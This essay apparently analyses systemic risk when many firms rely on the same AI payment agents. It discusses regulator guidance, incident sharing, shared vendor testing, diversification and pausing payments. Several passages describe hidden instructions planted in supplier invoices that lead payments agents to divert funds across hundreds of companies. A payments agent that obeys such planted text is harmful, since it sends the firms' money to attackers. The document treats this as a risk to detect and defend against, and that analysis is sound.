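The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, says that recent incidents show how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them, and that common technologies and providers are tying the financial system more closely together. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank is concerned about payments as well as trading, including pressure on liquidity, the ready cash that firms need. For example, if many companies' treasury agents read the same rumour about a bank, they might all withdraw their deposits on the same morning. Controls against diversion wouldn't stop these withdrawals, because every payment would be authorised.

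Breeden said in June that people still mostly used agents for recommendations and completed the purchases themselves. She expected the hardest questions to be how users consent, especially to many payments at once, and who is liable for errors and fraud. She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a person for every action an agent takes. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had already asked in April for more work on agents in payments. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the committee then thought firms weren't yet using agents in ways that threatened the financial system, but that this could change rapidly.

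In an October 2025 report to the G20, the FSB said a lack of data made dependence on shared suppliers and correlations between markets especially hard to monitor, according to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). A case study that the FSB (2025) published with its report looked at how critical and concentrated AI suppliers are, and how easily firms could replace them.

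The FSB's final guidance a year later asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must get human approval. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change is sensible because many of the controls in a payables department depend on how employees reason.

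The guidance is voluntary and addresses financial institutions, so it doesn't cover most companies. Financial-stability bodies also have little reason to worry about the $2.4 billion example, because losing 4.8% of its profit would not make a company fail or bring down its bank.

### Sharing incidents

Companies could pool their counts of bad payments, sorted by model version. In the duplicate-invoice example, ten companies together would normally see ten duplicates a month. After the update they would see about 30, a count that would occur by chance less than once in a million months. Ten companies are therefore enough to detect a tripled error rate, but detecting a 10% rise would take roughly 900.

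Managers may fear that reporting counts will lead to higher premiums or bad publicity, even though the counts reveal little about the company's business. Each company also bears the cost of reporting, while others get most of the benefit. DIGIT lists information-sharing about cyber threats among the FSB's 12 recommended practices, but a voluntary scheme would probably miss the companies with the worst results. Requiring vendors to collect the counts and publish any sharp rise might work better.

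### Testing the vendor once

Testing can be cheaper when many companies use the same model. To rule out a diversion rate above one in 10,000, an auditor would have to check 30,000 payments and find no diversions. At 20 minutes per payment, that would take 10,000 hours. No single company would pay for that, but if 1,000 companies split the cost, each would pay for ten hours.

KPMG cautions that a vendor's standard SOC 1 report may not address the risks from agents. Customers should check whether the report has control objectives written specifically for those risks. The report may also depend on each customer carrying out certain controls itself, such as having a person review exceptions. A vendor's AI certificate generally contains even less information about risks to financial reporting.

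A better report would give failure rates for a named model version on false invoices, hidden instructions and changed bank details. It still couldn't cover every customer's prompt and permissions. If the testers overlooked one kind of attack, all 1,000 companies would too.

### Spreading companies across vendors

In the table, moving from one model to ten cuts the largest loss from $2.4 billion to $240 million but makes a fault nearly ten times as likely in any year. The average loss doesn't change. A company that moves to a less popular vendor therefore pays for the move while most of the benefit goes to others, so companies will probably diversify too little on their own. The benefit is also smaller than in the table, because models from different vendors make many of the same mistakes.

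Regulators could press for diversity where a failure would do the most harm. Breeden raised the possibility of requiring key financial firms to keep completely separate backup systems, which would be expensive. The UK can already designate suppliers as critical to its financial sector and supervise them directly. Insurance Journal reported in April 2026 that the government hadn't used this power but expected to make its first decisions that year.

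### Looking for patterns across customers

Banks can see when many customers pay the same account, but they can't see the pattern when each false supplier uses a different one. A model developer sees the invoices. If the same hidden instruction reached 400 companies in one morning, the developer's software could find the repeated text within minutes and warn customers before most of them had paid.

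Letting a developer search its customers' data for suspicious passages would reduce privacy. Many businesses choose contracts under which the developer doesn't keep their data, and suppliers never agreed to let a developer search their invoices. Storing only hashes of the passages would expose less, but an attacker could defeat exact matching by changing a word in each copy. Developers also have a commercial reason to play down faults in their own models, and they can't see activity at companies that run downloaded models on their own computers.

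### One fix for every company

Shared vendors can also correct a fault for everyone at once. If the duplicate-payment fault costs each of 1,000 companies $10,000 a month and their shared vendor finds it after one month, they lose $10 million in total. If each company instead had its own version of the fault and took a year to find it, they would lose $120 million. Concentration could therefore reduce the average loss even while making the worst year much worse, provided that someone tells the vendor about the fault.

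Fixing a fault doesn't undo the damage it has already done. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand, which took days. A vendor could correct a payments agent just as fast and still have no way to recall the bank transfers the agent had already made.

Stopping payments while the vendor looks for the cause would help. Breeden suggested that markets might need guardrails that could halt trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. A halt would be less disruptive in accounts payable, because many suppliers give their customers 30 days to pay. A vendor could suspend payment requests from a suspect model version for two days, and companies could have staff pay the few bills that couldn't wait. The companies would have to agree to this in advance, and a vendor that expected complaints from thousands of customers might wait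 too long to suspend requests.
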